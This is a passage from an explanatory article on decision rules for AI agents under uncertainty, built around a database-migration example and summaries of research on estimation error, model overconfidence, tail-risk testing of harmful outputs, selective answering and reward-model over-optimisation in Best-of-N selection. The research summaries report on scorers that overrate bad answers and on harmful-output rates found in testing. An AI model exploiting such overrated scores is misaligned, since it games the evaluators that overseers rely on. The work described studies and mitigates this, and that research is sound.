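The agent can ask what could go wrong and add the corrupt backup to the list of scenarios itself, rather than relying on random draws to include it. The worst-case rule and minimax regret then need no draws. Expected loss still needs a probability for the new scenario, but a rough estimate can be enough for info-gap. With a 20-hour requirement, info-gap selects plan B whether the agent estimates the probability at 0% or 2%, because in both cases plan A fails the requirement when the probability reaches 16.9%, and plan B when it reaches 27.8%.

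### When the estimates are noisy

Suppose the agent drafts 16 plans that would all lose the same number of hours, and its estimate for each has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 hours. If the agent picks the plan with the lowest estimate, that estimate will be, on average, about 8.8 hours below the true loss. The gap would be 2.8 hours with two plans and 12.5 hours with 100.

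The individual estimates are unbiased, but selecting the lowest introduces an error, because the lowest is likely to be one that happened to come out too low. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and warned that people who choose by estimated value should expect to be disappointed on average.

The curse weakens as the options' true values get further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a simulation error that had made it seem to weaken faster than it does. With three equally good options, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54, more than twice the figure they first published, and the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time. At two standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment is 0.21 and the chooser picks the best option 92% of the time.

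*SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, shows that the extra loss from a wrong choice is limited by the estimation errors for only two candidates, the chosen plan and the best one. The agent chooses a plan only if its estimated loss is no higher than the best plan's. The chosen plan's true loss can therefore exceed the best plan's by at most the amount the agent underestimated the chosen plan's loss plus the amount it overestimated the best plan's loss. For example, suppose the best plan loses 12 hours but the agent estimates 14, and another plan loses 20 hours but the agent estimates 13. The agent picks the second plan and loses an extra 8 hours, within the limit of 7 + 2 = 9.

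According to *SAFER*, searching for the highest score tends to favor candidates that the training data do not cover, because the model is more likely to overrate those. Drawing more candidates makes the search more thorough but does not correct these errors. *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026) describes the same problem in language-model agents that repeatedly edit a prompt or program and keep the version with the best test score. That version may have scored well on those tests by luck and may do worse on other tasks.

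#### Why a maximum errs the other way

The worst-case rule uses each plan's highest loss estimate, which tends to be too high. If a plan's true loss is the same in each of eight scenarios, the highest of the eight noisy estimates overstates it by an average of 7.1 hours. With 30 scenarios, the average rises to 10.2 hours. The rule therefore penalises a plan that the agent has examined in more scenarios, even if the extra scenarios reveal no new danger.

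In the migration, this puts plan C, the fallback, at a disadvantage. It loses 40 hours in all three scenarios, so its highest estimate averages 44.2 hours. Plan B's highest estimate almost always comes from the corrupt backup, so it still averages 50. Plan B looks better than plan C in 18% of runs, compared with 8% if the agent estimates plan C's loss only once. If the agent examined plan C in 30 scenarios and plan B in only three, plan B would look better about half the time. The agent can reduce this problem by judging all plans in the same scenarios and estimating a constant loss only once.

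Taking the maximum of noisy loss estimates tends to overstate a plan's worst loss. When the agent then chooses the plan with the lowest maximum from a large set, that choice partly offsets the overestimate. With 16 equally good plans and eight equally bad scenarios, the estimate of the chosen plan's worst loss is typically about 2 hours too high.

#### Which rule noise affects most

With independent errors of this size in all nine entries of the migration table, expected loss selects plan B instead of plan A in 28% of runs. The worst-case rule changes its choice in 18% of runs. Minimax regret changes its choice in fewer than 1%, because plan B's largest regret is 28 hours lower than that of any other plan. The mistake under expected loss adds an average of only 3.8 hours, while the worst-case rule's mistake raises the largest possible loss by 10 hours.

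Minimax regret does less well when there are many plans, because it uses the lowest estimate in each scenario as its benchmark. If 16 plans are equally good in every scenario, their true regrets are all zero. But each benchmark is about 8.8 hours too low, so the plans' average regret in each scenario appears to be 8.8 hours. One overoptimistic estimate also raises the apparent regret of every other plan, much as plan D, the recovery firm, did.

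Smith and Winkler propose correcting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which move each estimate towards what the agent expected before making it. Suppose migration plans usually lose about 20 hours, with a standard deviation of 5. The agent estimates a loss of 10 hours for an unfamiliar plan, with a standard error of 10, and 12 hours for a familiar plan, with a standard error of 2. The correction gives 18 hours for the unfamiliar plan and about 13 for the familiar one, so the agent selects the familiar plan. If all the estimates had the same error and the same starting expectation, the correction would reduce the disappointment but not change the ranking. A pessimistic score, which lowers a plan's estimated value in proportion to its uncertainty, also favours the familiar plan.

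### How well language models estimate probabilities and costs

Language models' errors are often larger than random noise, and many are in a consistent direction. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked models how likely coding agents built on the same models were to fix software problems. When the models reviewed finished fixes, Gemini 3 Pro gave an average estimate of 77% when the true success rate was 22%, and GPT-5.2 Codex gave 73% when it was 35%.

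An agent choosing among plans needs the estimate before the work starts. Gemini's advance estimates of success averaged 99%, so they could differ little between easy and hard tasks. In pairs of one successful and one failed task, GPT-5.2 Codex's advance estimate was higher for the successful task about 62% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5's about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures come from 100 tasks and have wide margins of error.

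Kaddour and colleagues corrected almost all of GPT's average overconfidence by adjusting its estimates to match past results. This kind of correction does not help the model tell which tasks will fail. Extra training may help more. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained agents to state their confidence at each step, using the eventual success or failure of each attempt as feedback. For weak agents, stated confidence became a reliable early signal of the outcome. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) instead learns probabilities from data with a separate estimator and gives them to the agent. This improved the agent's decisions about when to gather more information, though the method depends on accurate probabilities.

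Overconfidence affects expected loss most, because that rule uses the probabilities directly. Gemini's average estimate implied a 23% chance of failure, but the true figure was about 3.4 times as high, at 78%. In the migration, an underestimate of that size would not change the choice, because plan A keeps the lowest expected loss until the probability of a corrupt backup is more than four times the estimated 2%. But the tests measured common failures, and a model could be much further off about rare ones.

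#### Errors in estimated costs

Newer models also misjudge how long their own work will take. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) had agents forecast their running time on 222 tasks and compared the forecasts with separate runs. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 for Fable 5.1, 2.9 for GPT-6 Astra and 3.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were too high, including 83% of Sol's. Sol overestimated by a factor of about three on average, and the factor differed only slightly between short and long tasks.

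If the agent tripled every loss in the migration table, the worst-case rule, minimax regret and expected loss would still select the same plans. Info-gap robustness would not, because the user states the requirement in real hours, so it would not triple with the estimates. With a requirement of 20 hours, the rule would switch from plan B to plan A, because plan B's estimated expected loss would be 27.5 hours, which exceeds the requirement, and plan A's would be 16.2.

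More likely, the agent overestimates the losses from its own work threefold but correctly estimates the 40-hour wait for the user. Plan B then appears to lose 150 hours if the backup is corrupt, so its largest regret becomes 110 hours. Plan C's is 34 hours, so minimax regret switches to plan C. An agent with records of past tasks could divide its forecasts by three, but it would need to know which losses to correct.

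Whether an agent's estimates are too high or too low depends on what it is estimating. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models from 2025 to predict how many tokens each would use on coding tasks. Tokens are the units of text that models process and developers pay for. All eight models predicted too few, and the correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39. A correction learned from running times would therefore make the token estimates worse.

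Token use also varies between runs of the same task. Bai and colleagues ran each model four times on each problem. The longest run typically used about twice as many tokens as the shortest, and in extreme cases up to 30 times as many. An entry in a loss table may therefore stand for a wide range of losses in the same scenario. An average is enough to calculate expected loss, but the worst-case rule depends on the largest loss, which an average can hide.

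### Rare harms and forecasts of the worst case

The agent can also cause a rare loss itself, for instance by deleting the wrong table while carrying out plan A. Ordinary tests can miss such failures, but developers can estimate their probability by running the model many times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most probable answer, but it complied at least once with 74% of them when 10,000 answers were sampled per request.

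Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then correct for this by multiplying each answer's count by a weight, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered model once in 10. A sample of 500 answers from the altered model will contain about 50 harmful ones, with an average weight of 0.001. Dividing their total weight, 0.05, by 500 gives the correct probability of 1 in 10,000.

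This method requires access to the model's internals and a reliable judge of harm. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead sample from the unaltered model and periodically shift effort towards partial answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event.

A precise estimate for one request may be a poor guide to the next. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests without trying to defeat the safeguards, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19%. An agent's chance of making a serious mistake in a migration could likewise depend on how the user phrases the task.

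#### Extrapolating from the highest risks

The worst-case rule needs the largest loss, which may not appear in any test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate it with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For each test query they estimate p, the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score:

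ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher score means a higher risk. They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here S(ψ) is the share of queries with scores above ψ, and a and b are the fitted slope and intercept. Extending the line to S = 1/n gives the score that about one query in n will exceed, which serves as a forecast of the highest risk among n queries. The method predicts that the highest score will rise about as much between 1,000 and 10,000 queries as it does between 100 and 1,000.

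In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual highest probability 72% of the time. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were that close 86% of the time. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

A tenfold error can change which plan the expected-loss rule selects. In the migration, plan A is best if the probability of a corrupt backup is 2%, and plan B if it is 20%. The forecasts could still help decide whether a danger belongs on the scenario list. Using them with the worst-case rule would also require specifying how many tasks the forecast should cover, because the highest risk among a million migrations is likely to exceed the highest among a hundred.

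Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution. Even then, a small test set can miss a rare kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that the error in the forecast has three main parts:

- Random noise from the particular test set, which usually makes the forecast too high.
- Curvature in the true relationship, which can make it too high or too low.
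- A kind of input that is missing from the test set, which makes it too low.

In one of the paper's experiments, an agent had to cross a grid, and about 0.15% of the grids contained many traps. A test set of 96 grids has an 87% chance of containing none of these, about the same as the chance that eight futures miss the corrupt backup. The traps can't be predicted from the scores on ordinary grids. A later set of 1,920 grids contains about three grids with many traps on average.

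The problem also occurs with real user prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum used the method to forecast the highest probability that a response to a toxic prompt would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They propose training the model so that its highest risks follow the fitted line more closely. In their two main experiments, this training reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60 and lowered the worst risks. The largest language model they trained had 8 billion parameters, so this training remains untested on the most capable models.

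Other estimators err in the opposite direction. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) found that a method based on a model's internal activity mainly overestimated rare events. Models also differ in how often they make severe errors. In *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), two small models made between 53,000 and 63,000 very severe errors per million queries, while two larger ones made about 3,000. These rates are direct counts, because the curves the study fitted to the severity scores describe the shape of those scores but do not reliably predict more extreme errors.

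### When one model writes the plans, the scenarios and the losses

When the same language model drafts the plans, generates the scenarios and estimates the losses, one mistaken assumption can affect all three. For example, a model that assumes the backups work will draft plan A without a backup test and leave S3 off the list of scenarios.

The next table shows what happens if the agent leaves out S3 and adds its 2% probability to S1.

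| Rule | Plan selected | What the agent calculates | What is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | A | Expected loss of 3.4 hours | 5.4 hours |
| Minimax regret | B | Largest regret of 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Worst-case rule | B | Largest loss of 12 hours | 50 hours |
| Info-gap, 20-hour requirement | A or B | Acceptable whatever the probabilities | A fails if S3 is above 16.9%, B above 27.8% |

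This shared error distorts info-gap robustness most. The rule is meant to measure how much error a plan can withstand, but here it implies that no error in the probabilities could make either plan unacceptable. The worst-case rule's result is also badly wrong, since the user could lose four times the supposed maximum.

A single AI model can influence several stages of energy planning. In Ross and Ross (2026), *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, one model simulates five experts discussing Germany's energy transition. The simulated experts choose 15 factors, such as policies and technologies, with three possible states each, and score how each state affects the others. A program uses the scores to generate possible futures. The same model then simulates the stakeholders who choose a preferred future and the experts who turn it into numbers for an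 energy model.

Ross and Ross tell the simulated experts to challenge one another, and they keep transcripts of more than 250,000 words so that people can check each decision. They also add random shocks to the scores to test whether the futures remain consistent. The simulated experts themselves agreed on the size of the shocks. This test protects against small errors in the scores but cannot add a sixteenth factor that the experts overlooked.

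Models can still help build scenarios when people check the results. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.2 Instant identify the uncertainties, options and goals in the lake pollution problem and then write a simulation. It produced an acceptable version after a few rounds of human correction. The lake problem is a standard example with public code, so the model may have seen it in training. They therefore repeated the test on an electricity market problem that earlier studies had modelled in different ways, and the result was again acceptable after human corrections.

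Using several models may help less than expected, because they can make the same mistakes. Kaddour and colleagues had three models predict, before any work began, whether an attempt at each task would succeed. The models agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. When told to look for problems, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were correct.

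An agent can get more independent evidence from outside the models. Records of past migrations might show how often backups fail, and a test restore would show whether this one works. If neither is available, the agent can ask a separate model to list ways a migration could fail before showing it any of the plans, so that they don't influence the list.

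## How much performance worst-case rules give up

Critics of the worst-case rule say it is too conservative because it gives up good results in likely scenarios to protect against unlikely ones. In the database migration, choosing plan C (stop and ask) over plan A (migrate in place), as the rule requires, loses an average of 34.6 hours.

Some of that caution adds little to the expected loss. Moving from plan A to plan B, the staged copy, adds 3.76 hours to the expected loss and lowers the largest possible loss by 50 hours. Moving from plan B to plan C adds 30.84 hours to the expected loss and lowers the largest possible loss by only 10. For each hour taken off the largest possible loss, the move from B to C therefore adds about 41 times as much expected loss as the move from A to B.

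The worst-case rule would select plan C even if it lost 49 hours, because plan B can lose 50. The agent would then lose about 40 more hours on average than with plan B, in order to save one hour in a scenario with a probability of 2%.

### Harsanyi's traveller

The best-known argument that worst-case rules give up too much comes from Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* Someone who lives in New York has two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one there and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. The Chicago job starts the next day, so taking it means flying, and the plane might crash. Because dying in a crash is worse than having a bad job, the worst-case rule selects the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job is. Harsanyi adds that someone who followed this rule could never cross a street, drive over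 a bridge or get married.

Harsanyi accepts that the worst-case rule sometimes gives sensible results, but he argues that this happens only when its choice has the highest possible expected utility, or close to it. When maximizing expected utility would lead to very different results, he thinks it is always the better guide.

The traveller example is an easy case for a critic of the worst-case rule, because everyone knows that crashes are rare. The traveller has good accident statistics and cares a great deal about the better job, so the example does not meet John Rawls's conditions for using the rule. It therefore refutes the rule as a general guide, but not Rawls's restricted use of it.

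In another of Harsanyi's examples, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Rawls's principle of giving priority to the worst-off person seems to require giving the drug to the cancer patient. Rawls replied that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", which does not apply to small-scale decisions. Harsanyi objected that a society faces the same choice when it allocates medical care among hundreds of thousands of patients, and asked at what number of people the moral principles are supposed to change.

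Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, also distinguishes maximin as a standard of fairness from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty. He calls them "two very different things" and defends the standard without relying on the rule. This reply may protect his theory of justice, but it doesn't justify an agent's use of the rule for everyday tasks.

Harsanyi also assumes that the traveller has no chance of dying soon from anything except a plane crash. If the table also includes a fatal traffic accident in New York, which the traveller would avoid by leaving, then death is the worst outcome of both jobs and the rule ranks them equally. Rawls breaks ties between societies by comparing their second-worst-off members. Applied to scenarios, the same method selects Chicago, because the second-worst outcome there is an excellent job.

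### Why the fallback plan wins

The traveller's choice is an instance of a general result. Suppose a fallback plan loses c hours in every scenario. The worst-case rule selects it whenever each active plan loses more than c hours in at least one scenario. The rule compares only the plans' largest losses, so the active plans' results in all other scenarios make no difference.

Improving an active plan may not be enough to make the worst-case rule choose it. The rule rejects even plan E, which tests the backup before migrating, because E's largest loss is one hour more than plan C's.

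Adding a scenario to the list can raise an active plan's largest loss but never lower it. Suppose one in 20 of the scenarios a model generates would make every active plan lose more than 40 hours. A list of 10 independently generated scenarios has a 40% chance of containing at least one of these, and a list of 50 has a 92% chance. An agent that lists more scenarios will therefore stop more often, even though it has learned nothing new about the database. Removing unrealistic scenarios reduces this effect but does not eliminate it, because one realistic disaster is enough to make the agent stop. Milder rules, such as CVaR or the worst case over a limited set of probabilities, restrict the influence of very unlikely scenarios.

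The result assumes that the fallback's loss is constant, but waiting often carries its own risks. For example, the old server might fail while the agent waits for an answer, causing a loss of 120 hours unless the data has already moved. Like the scenario in which the user is away for a month, this possibility changes the worst-case choice to plan B. Yet a 1% chance of failure adds only 0.8 hours to plan C's expected loss. Leaving out a scenario that hardly affects expected loss can therefore change which plan is chosen under the worst-case rule.

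An agent can easily make this omission if it considers what could go wrong only for the plans that change something. It then lists many disasters for plans A and B but leaves plan C at 40 hours in every scenario. To compare the plans fairly, it also has to consider what could go wrong if it does nothing.

The loss from stopping can also grow as an agent stops more often. If each question takes the user half an hour, an agent that stops on 1,000 migrations uses 500 hours of the user's time. The questions will also pile up, so many will wait longer than 40 hours. A loss table for a single migration doesn't show the total time or the added delay.

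### The price of robustness

Optimisation researchers have studied how to get most of the protection of worst-case planning while giving up less performance. In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim considered linear optimisation problems, in which a planner chooses quantities to get the most value while staying within certain limits. Some of the numbers in those limits are uncertain, and each may differ from its estimate by up to a known amount. Their term "the price of robustness" means the value the planner gives up to stay within the limits despite these errors.

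Allen Soyster's earlier method, published in 1973, protects against every uncertain number taking its worst value at once. Bertsimas and Sim instead let the planner set a budget of uncertainty, written Γ (gamma), for each limit. The solution must stay within the limit no matter which Γ of the uncertain numbers take their worst values together. A budget of zero ignores the uncertainty, and a budget that covers all the uncertain numbers gives Soyster's method.

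"The Price of Robustness" (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004) includes a knapsack problem, in which the planner chooses from 200 items to get the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit. Each item may weigh up to 10% more or less than estimated. Ignoring this uncertainty gives a value of 5,592, but the chosen items then have about a 50% chance of exceeding the limit. Choosing items that stay within the limit even if every one is 10% heavier than estimated gives 5,283, which is 5.5% less. Allowing for only about 37 such errors at once gives 5,506, which is 1.5% less than ignoring the uncertainty, and the chance of exceeding the limit is at most about 0.6%.

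This works because the errors are independent and equally likely to go in either direction, so they tend to cancel out. Soyster's method protects against all 200 items being at their heaviest, although the chance of that is negligible.

An agent could apply the same idea to a plan with many steps. Suppose a migration has ten steps that normally take an hour each, but a step that fails takes 11 hours. The strict worst case is 110 hours, so the worst-case rule would select a fallback that takes 40 hours. If the agent budgets for at most two failures, the worst case is 30 hours and it goes ahead with the migration. If each step has an independent 2% chance of failing, the chance of more than two failures is about 1 in 1,200. The migration's expected loss is 12 hours, so using the budget saves an average of 28 hours over the fallback.

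A budget doesn't help when a single failure can cause the disaster. In the original migration table, plan A loses 100 hours if the backup is corrupt, so allowing for even one failure makes plan C the choice again. The probabilities also depend on the failures being independent. If the agent has misread the documentation, all ten steps might fail for the same reason, and a budget of two would make the plan look safer than it is.

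### Cautious and committed planners

Two studies from 2026 measured how much performance language models lose by being cautious, although neither tested maximin itself. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that guess at missing facts with agents that don't. One task was Coin Collector, a text game with nine rooms. The agent knows which room contains the coin but not how the rooms connect.

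A cautious agent relies only on connections between rooms that it has seen. It moves to an unexplored room, observes what is there, and calls the model again to plan the next stage. A committed agent guesses the missing connections, plans a full route to the coin, and replans if the game rejects a move. In some runs, the committed agent also received ten statistics about the layouts, for example that room 2 is directly east of room 1 in 86% of them.

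Huang and colleagues also tested a hybrid agent that starts out committed and becomes cautious after a certain number of failed attempts. A failed attempt is a stage of planning that ends in a rejected move or otherwise does not reach the coin. The table gives averages over DeepSeek-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B when the models wrote the moves themselves.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Failed attempts per task | Model calls per task |
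|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 100% | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Committed, no statistics | 99% | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Committed, with statistics | 100% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Hybrid, with statistics | 100% | 1.1 | 2.9 |

All the agents solved nearly every task, so caution did not reduce success. Caution nearly eliminated failed attempts but took more model calls. The committed agent made 42% fewer calls than the cautious one with the statistics, but only 13% fewer without them, because most of its guesses were then wrong and it had to keep replanning.

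With the statistics, commitment saves about 1.8 model calls per task but adds about 1.5 failures, so it is worthwhile only if avoiding a failure is worth less than about 1.2 calls, not counting the call that produced the failed plan. Without the statistics, that threshold falls to about 0.2 calls. The hybrid agent does best when avoiding a failure is worth between about 0.7 and 1.5 calls. In Coin Collector, a rejected move leaves the agent where it was, so a failure does almost no harm. A failed step on a live database could do damage that far outweighs any saving in model calls.

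The results were less consistent on a second task, a version of the household simulation ALFWorld in which the agent has to find an object and move it to another room. When the models wrote the actions directly, the cautious agent with DeepSeek-Flash again had fewer failures but made more calls, with 1.3 failures and 5.7 calls per task, compared with 2.8 failures and 3.8 calls for the committed agent. But in a ten-problem test with Gemini-3-Flash, the cautious agent had fewer failures and also made slightly fewer calls.

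When DeepSeek-Flash instead wrote a formal description of the household for a conventional planning program to solve, the cautious version did worse on every measure. It solved 63% of the tasks, compared with 75% for the committed version, had slightly more failures, and needed about twice as many calls. A cautious agent has to revise its description after every stage, which gives it more chances to make a mistake. On Coin Collector, for example, nearly all of the cautious version's failures happened because DeepSeek-Flash had not updated its own location.

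Committed agents also tended to treat the statistics almost as facts. When the models wrote formal descriptions, they often entered likely connections as though they had observed them. Gemini-3-Flash sometimes reasserted a likely connection after observing that it wasn't there. When it was given the statistics, its failures from contradicting known facts rose from 0.47 to 0.79 per task, although its total failures fell.

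Treating likely assumptions as facts becomes more dangerous as a plan gets longer. If a route depends on four independent connections that each have an 86% chance of existing, the route has only a 55% chance of working. In the migration, an agent that turned "the backup is probably sound" into "the backup is sound" would drop the possibility of a corrupt backup from its loss table. Huang and colleagues calculated the statistics from the same problems they used for testing, so the figures were exactly right, and the tests did not measure what happens when such information is wrong.

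The study also doesn't show how much performance caution alone gives up, because the cautious agents never received the statistics. A cautious agent could use them to decide which room to explore first without relying on a guessed route, and might then need fewer calls without many more failures. The cautious agents in the study only avoid guessing at the layout. A maximin agent would instead follow the worst-case rule, comparing plans by their results in the worst layout that fits its observations.

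### Withholding answers under a risk limit

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) studies a form of caution closer to plan C. In its setting, an organisation such as a hospital runs its own specialised language model and must keep the share of wrong answers it releases below a fixed limit. For each question, the system either releases the model's answer or withholds it. An automatic check then shows whether the answer was right, and the system uses the result in later decisions.

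The system measures confidence by asking the model the same question five times and seeing how often the answers agree. It considers 15 possible confidence thresholds and keeps a running score for each, starting at 1. After every answer that a threshold would have released, the system multiplies that threshold's score by:

1 − λ × (e − α)

Here e is 1 if the answer was wrong and 0 if it was right, α is the risk limit, and λ sets how strongly the score responds. The system treats a threshold as safe once its score is high enough. It uses the most permissive safe threshold, and withholds every answer if no threshold is safe.

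A stricter limit requires much more evidence. With λ at 0.5 and a limit of 5%, a right answer multiplies the score by 1.025 and a wrong one by 0.525, so it takes about 26 right answers to offset one wrong answer. With a limit of 20%, it takes between five and six.

Khosravi and Huo tested the system on eight sets of questions in medicine, law, finance, science and mathematics. Without the system, the models' error rates ranged from 5% to 34%. The averages in the table give each set equal weight and count a set with no released answers as zero.

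| Risk limit | Question sets with any answers released | Average share of answers released |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 of 8 | 9% |
| 10% | 3 of 8 | 21% |
| 15% | 5 of 8 | 37% |
| 20% | 8 of 8 | 58% |
| 25% | 8 of 8 | 79% |
| 30% | 8 of 8 | 92% |

The system stayed within the limit in all 480 test runs, but when the limit was 5%, it did so mostly by withholding everything. The one exception was a set of school mathematics problems on which the model was wrong only 5% of the time anyway.

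A small change in the limit can greatly change how many answers the system releases. In another test, the researchers kept training a medical model while it answered questions from a health licensing exam. The system released nothing at limits of 20% and 25%, then released 91% of answers at 30%. The model's overall error rate was 28.5%, so the system needed to filter out very few answers at the 30% limit.

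How often a system refuses to answer also depends on the method. Khosravi and Huo compared their method with an older one, conformal risk control, at one risk limit for each question set. The older method withheld every answer on six of the eight sets, while theirs released 39% to 72% of answers on those six. An inefficient safety method can therefore give up more performance than the risk limit requires, much as an overly strict penalty for uncertainty can in Best-of-N selection.

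When caution is well directed, the system withholds mainly answers that are likely to be wrong. With a limit of 40% on competition mathematics problems, it released 88% of answers at the easiest level and 6% at the hardest. At the hardest level, 51% of the released answers were right, compared with 26% of all the model's answers.

A limit on the error rate is much less strict than maximin. Any answer might be wrong, so if a wrong answer is worse than no answer, maximin withholds every answer. A system that released nothing would score no errors in these tests, because withheld answers don't count as errors. Khosravi and Huo therefore report both the error rate and the share of answers released.

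To judge whether the caution is worthwhile, the user also has to assign a loss to each withheld answer. On medical exam questions with a limit of 20%, the system released 39.4% of answers, of which 11.4% were wrong. For every 100 questions, it withheld about 27 wrong answers and 34 right ones. Withholding those answers is better than releasing everything if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 1.25 times the benefit of a right one. A hospital would probably accept that trade, but someone using the same model to draft revision notes might not.

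## Experiments with cautious selection in language models and learned planners

An agent can be cautious about its scorer, which may overrate a bad plan, or about the world, where a plan can turn out badly even if the scorer rated it correctly. Most experiments on cautious selection with language models study caution about the scorer. Researchers sample many answers to a question and compare ways of picking one. The closest test of caution about the world uses simulated robots.

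### Several reward models instead of one

An early test of caution about the scorer comes from Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five small reward models on the same data, varying only the random starting values and the order of the examples. A much larger reward model stood in for human judgement. A language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt, and the researchers selected one by combining the five scores in one of three ways:

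- The mean of the five scores.
- The lowest of the five scores. This is the worst-case rule, with reward models in place of scenarios.
- The mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, which penalises answers on which the reward models disagree.

The three methods can each select a different answer. In this invented example, higher scores are better and λ is 0.5, the value that worked best for Coste and colleagues.

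| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10, 10, 9, 9, 2 | 8.0 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Y | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7.0 | 7 | 7.0 |
| Z | 8, 8, 8, 8, 6 | 7.6 | 6 | 7.3 |

The mean selects X, although one reward model rates it very badly. The lowest score selects Y, and the penalised mean selects Z.

Human raters often disagree about which of two answers is better, so the researchers also ran a version in which they mislabelled 25% of the training comparisons. In that version, selecting by the mean led to *over-optimisation*, where beyond some number of samples the large model's scores for the selected answers fell even though their mean scores kept rising. The other two methods showed no over-optimisation, and none of the three did when the labels were correct.

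All three methods beat a single reward model, by up to about 30% with correct labels and 75% with mislabelled data. Much of the benefit therefore came from using five reward models instead of one, and combining them cautiously mattered mainly when the training data were noisy. Coste and colleagues also warn that using the lowest score can reduce performance because it is conservative. Using the lowest score also gives no protection against an error that all five models share, which is a real possibility when they learn from the same data.

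### Why Best-of-N can get worse with more samples

Suppose 10% of a language model's answers are correct, and another 0.1% are wrong but get the reward model's top score. The reward model ranks all the other answers correctly. Best-of-N then returns a correct answer 65% of the time with 10 samples and 95% of the time with 50. With 512 samples, this falls to 60%, because the samples often include at least one of the overrated answers. With 5,000 samples, it is below 1%.

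Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this problem mathematically. They measure a reward model's error by averaging it over the answers the language model normally writes. This average can be small even if the reward model is badly wrong about a few rare answers, and a large sample is likely to include some of them.

They also prove a limit on what any selection method can guarantee. Let ε be the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error, and let C measure how rare good answers are. If the best answer has a probability of 1 in 1,600, for example, C is 1,600. When C is at least 16, every method can fall short of the best answer's true reward by at least:

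¼ × √C × ε

When C is 1,600, this is ten times the typical error. It is a worst-case result because it allows for any true reward that fits the reward model's average error.

Best-of-N can come close to this limit only under strict conditions and with a well-chosen N. Huang and colleagues propose a method that reaches the limit and doesn't get worse as N grows. Instead of returning the answer with the highest score, it accepts or rejects sampled answers at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be accepted. It aims for a distribution that has a high average score without moving too far from the language model's own distribution. They measure that distance with a statistic called the chi-squared divergence, which leads to this formula:

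p(y) = p₀(y) × max(0, (r(y) − c) / β)

Here p₀(y) is the probability that the language model writes answer y, p(y) is the probability that the method returns it, and r(y) is the answer's score. A larger β keeps p closer to p₀, and c is a cutoff chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1.

In the example, suppose the overrated answers score 1, the correct ones 0.9 and the rest 0.2. If β is 0.05, the cutoff is about 0.41, and the method returns a correct answer 98.8% of the time and an overrated one 1.2% of the time. The method approaches these rates as it takes more samples.

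The drawback is that the formula limits every rare answer in the same way, including those that deserve their high scores. If the 0.1% were brilliant answers instead of overrated ones, the method would still return them only 1.2% of the time.

This problem is smaller for an agent that drafts only a few plans. In the example, Best-of-8 returns an overrated answer less than 1% of the time. A planner that searches thousands of candidate plans is much more likely to choose an overrated one.

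### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, call the method of Huang and colleagues, who include Block, "overly conservative". They say it penalises all unusual answers equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. They also say it prevents the decline at large N but usually struggles to beat Best-of-N when N is set to its best value.

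Their alternative is a pessimistic score for each answer:

pessimistic score = r − λ × ‖P − T‖²

T is a list of numbers from inside the reward model that represents the answer, and P is a second network's prediction of those numbers. Yu and colleagues train the second network only on ordinary answers, so its predictions should be accurate for ordinary answers and poor for unusual ones. A large prediction error is therefore a sign that the reward model may be unreliable on that answer. The constant λ sets the size of the penalty.

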